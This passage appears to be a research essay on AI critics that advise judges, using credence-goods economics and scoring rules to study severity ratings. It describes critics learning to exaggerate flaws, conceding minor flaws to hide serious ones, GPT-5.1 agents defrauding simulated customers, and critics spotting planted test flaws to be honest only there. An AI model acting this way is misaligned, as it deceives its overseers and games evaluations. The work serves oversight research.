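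A second decision model, from another company, showed a similar pattern on six of seven sets of ratings. The researchers could not identify the cause. They suggest that the judges may read the marking scheme too literally, share habits from training, or be reluctant to award the top levels. Disagreement among the human raters could also have contributed, in which case some apparent errors may not be errors.

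A judge who wants a second opinion should prefer a critic from a different developer, but shouldn't assume that its mistakes are independent. A working exploit or a written repair is better than a second opinion, if one exists.

### Showing the customer the worn part

Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can affect an expert's conclusions. Studies funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies. An AI critic's closest equivalent to an interest is whatever its training rewarded.

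Economists have studied a similar problem in repair shops. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the common advice to ask the mechanic to put any replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something, but a customer who doesn't know how much wear is normal still can't tell whether the part needed replacing.

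Economists call such services credence goods, because the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. The seller can do too little, do too much, or charge for work they didn't do. Some evidence suggests that customers are right to worry. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

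In their model, sellers will be honest when customers are alike and have the repair done by whoever diagnoses the problem, and when either the customer can verify which repair the seller carried out or the seller is liable if the problem remains.

Verification works through prices. Suppose a minor repair costs the mechanic 2 and a major one costs 6, as in the simulated markets in Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026). If the mechanic charges 3 and 8, the major repair earns a profit of 2 instead of 1, so the mechanic will recommend it to everyone. At prices of 4 and 7, the minor repair is more profitable, so cars with major problems will stay broken. At 3 and 7, the mechanic earns 1 either way and has no reason to mislead anyone. Customers can work this out and will pay more for honest advice, so the mechanic does best by setting equal mark-ups.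 Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that this holds even if the town has only one mechanic.

A developer could reward a critic equally whether it calls a flaw fatal or trivial. The judge would then know that the critic has nothing to gain from exaggerating the flaw's severity.

But equal rewards give the critic no reason to get the severity right. In the model, sellers diagnose every problem correctly, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that a seller who earns the same either way will be honest. This is reasonable for mechanics, most of whom would feel at least slightly guilty about cheating a customer. An AI critic may have no such inclination to be honest. If the reward ignores its severity ratings, it will keep rating severity roughly as it did after earlier training, with any habit of exaggeration intact.

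Liability has a different weakness, which is that exaggeration is harder to detect than understatement. A customer who needed a major repair and got a minor one will notice because the car still doesn't work, while one who got an unnecessary new engine drives away satisfied. Similarly, if a critic dismisses a serious flaw, the damage may eventually become obvious. But if the critic calls a harmless flaw fatal, the judge rejects the work and nobody finds out that the work would have been fine. A developer who penalizes only the mistakes they discover will therefore penalize understatement more than exaggeration, and the critic can protect itself by calling everything serious.

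### What a critic gains by exaggerating or conceding

Training can reward a critic for exaggerating even if nobody intended that. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. They told the contractors to favour accurate, concise critiques and to avoid nitpicks. But a contractor could mark down a nitpick only after recognizing it as one, so a trivial complaint that sounded serious could earn the same reward as an important one.

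In its review of the file-access function, for example, CriticGPT could have begun by warning that error messages might reveal sensitive information, or by noting that the function compares paths character by character. The path comparison is the real vulnerability, but if judges react more strongly to the words "sensitive information", a critic rewarded for convincing them will learn to put the error messages first. It can do this without saying anything false, so checking its facts more carefully won't correct the habit.

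Rewarding a critic when the judge accepts the work creates the opposite incentive. A company might do this with a critic that helps prepare its products for outside review. Finding nothing wrong would look suspicious, so the critic may do best to concede some small flaws. The judge might confirm that a variable has a misleading name and that a comment is out of date, and conclude that the critic is thorough and fair. But an honest critic of a good program would report the same flaws, so these concessions barely help the judge tell whether the critic has left out something serious.

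Erlei and Meub tested how AI systems respond to a related temptation. In their simulated markets, four copies of GPT-5.1 sold repairs to four others. On average, half the customers had a major problem, and only the sellers knew which ones. Without special instructions, the sellers tried to defraud customers whenever the rules allowed it. When the researchers told them to care about everyone's total earnings, fraud almost disappeared.

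In theory, making repairs verifiable should have doubled total earnings in these markets. But when the same agents traded for 16 rounds, the markets did no better with verification than without it. The AI customers looked for low prices and ignored the mark-ups, so sellers had little reason to offer equal ones. Letting customers recognize sellers they had dealt with before had only small and inconsistent effects on honesty. Sellers instructed to dislike unequal outcomes almost never did too little in these longer markets, but they did unnecessary work much more often. A well-meaning critic could similarly protect judges from serious flaws by overrating minor ones.

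These agents were following prompts in a game with explicit payoffs, and nobody had trained them as critics. The experiment shows that a capable model may exploit a customer's ignorance when doing so raises its payoff, and that a rule that should remove this incentive can fail if the customer doesn't understand it. The experiment doesn't measure how often trained critics misstate severity.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, found that disclosing an AI system's objective can help. In some of his markets, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI system and choose its objective. When customers could see the objective, they favoured sellers whose AI systems took other people's earnings into account, and these markets became very efficient. The gains disappeared when the objective was hidden.

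A judge would likewise benefit from knowing what a critic's training rewarded. But in Erlei's markets, the disclosed objective was an instruction the AI system received. A developer can publish the formula it used to reward a critic, but can't be sure what the critic learned from it.

### Scoring critics on flaws of known severity

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. His example was a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't assess it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can check it by looking up. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things must know something other people don't. Similarly, a judge can trust a critic's severity ratings more if the critic has done well on flaws whose severity people later established.

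Suppose a critic says that each of 40 flaws is 90% likely to be fatal, and 24 of them turn out to be. A simple way to score these ratings is the mean squared error. Count each fatal flaw as 1 and each non-fatal flaw as 0, subtract the critic's probability, square the result, and take the average. Lower scores are better:

rating every flaw 90%: [24 × (1 − 0.9)² + 16 × (0 − 0.9)²] ÷ 40 = 0.33

rating every flaw 60%: [24 × (1 − 0.6)² + 16 × (0 − 0.6)²] ÷ 40 = 0.24

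The critic would have scored better by saying 60%, which is the true share of fatal flaws. This is no accident. If a share p of the flaws is fatal and the critic gives them all a probability r, its score is:

mean squared error = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The critic can't change the second term, which is 0.24 here, so it does best by making r equal to p. The penalty is the same whether it exaggerates or understates by a given amount.

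Not every reasonable-looking score has this property. The proof verifier that Shao and colleagues trained was rewarded according to the absolute difference between its score and the experts', without squaring it. That may be fine for a verifier that has to pick one of three grades. But if a developer used absolute differences to score probabilities, the critic would do better by exaggerating:

| Probability the critic gives all 40 flaws | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
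|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A critic that gives every flaw a 60% chance of being fatal is perfectly calibrated on this set, but it can't help a judge decide which flaws to worry about. Squared error also rewards critics for separating fatal flaws from the rest. A critic that gives 90% to 20 of the flaws, of which 18 are fatal, and 30% to the other 20, of which 6 are fatal, has a mean squared error of 0.15.

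Forty flaws are enough to show that a rating of 90% is exaggerated, but too few to show how much to correct it. If 24 of the 40 are fatal, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

The mix of flaws in the test also matters. Suppose the 40 flaws rated 90% came from a test with 30 fatal flaws and 30 harmless ones. The critic gave that rating to 24 of the fatal flaws and 16 of the harmless ones, so the rating has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If one in ten of the flaws the critic finds in ordinary use is fatal, a flaw with this rating has a 14% chance of being fatal. A judge who had learned from the test to read "90%" as "60%" would still greatly overestimate that chance.

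The critic must also be unable to tell which flaws are part of the test, or it could learn to be honest only about those. McAleese and colleagues tested a similar ability. They paid contractors to insert bugs into programs, then trained other models to guess whether someone had tampered with a program. This was difficult for small models, but performance improved steadily with size, so a much larger critic might recognize planted flaws. Using real flaws with a known history avoids this problem, unless the critic's training data described them.

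### Flaws that nobody understands yet

The main limitation of these tests is that developers can only use flaws whose severity people already know. Judges most need a critic's opinion on flaws that people can't assess, and a critic that does well on the tests may still misjudge those.

A critic with an excellent record might have learned to recognize how serious flaws are, or to predict how serious experts will say they are. If the experts rated every flaw in the test correctly, either kind of critic would get the same score. The two would differ on a flaw like the missing check in OpenBSD. A competent reviewer who didn't know about the second bug that made it dangerous could have called it minor, and a critic that predicts experts' ratings would do the same.

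A developer can sort the known flaws by how long experts took to settle their severity, then check whether the critic's error grows with that time. If the error doubles between flaws that took an hour and flaws that took a month, the judge should expect the critic to do even worse on flaws whose severity experts haven't settled. If the error stays the same, that is mildly encouraging, but the hardest flaws may be of a kind that the test didn't include.

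A better test would follow Goldman's eclipse example and ask for ratings before anyone knows the answer. A developer could collect unrepaired gaps that mathematicians have found in proofs, record the critic's estimate of the probability that each is fatal, and score the estimates as people repair the proofs or refute the theorems. The critic couldn't score well by repeating an expert consensus, because there wouldn't be one yet.

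The results would take years to arrive, and the easier gaps would probably be settled first. A critic with a very good record after five years would have earned it mostly on the easier gaps, so a judge would still have to decide how far to trust its ratings of the gaps still open.
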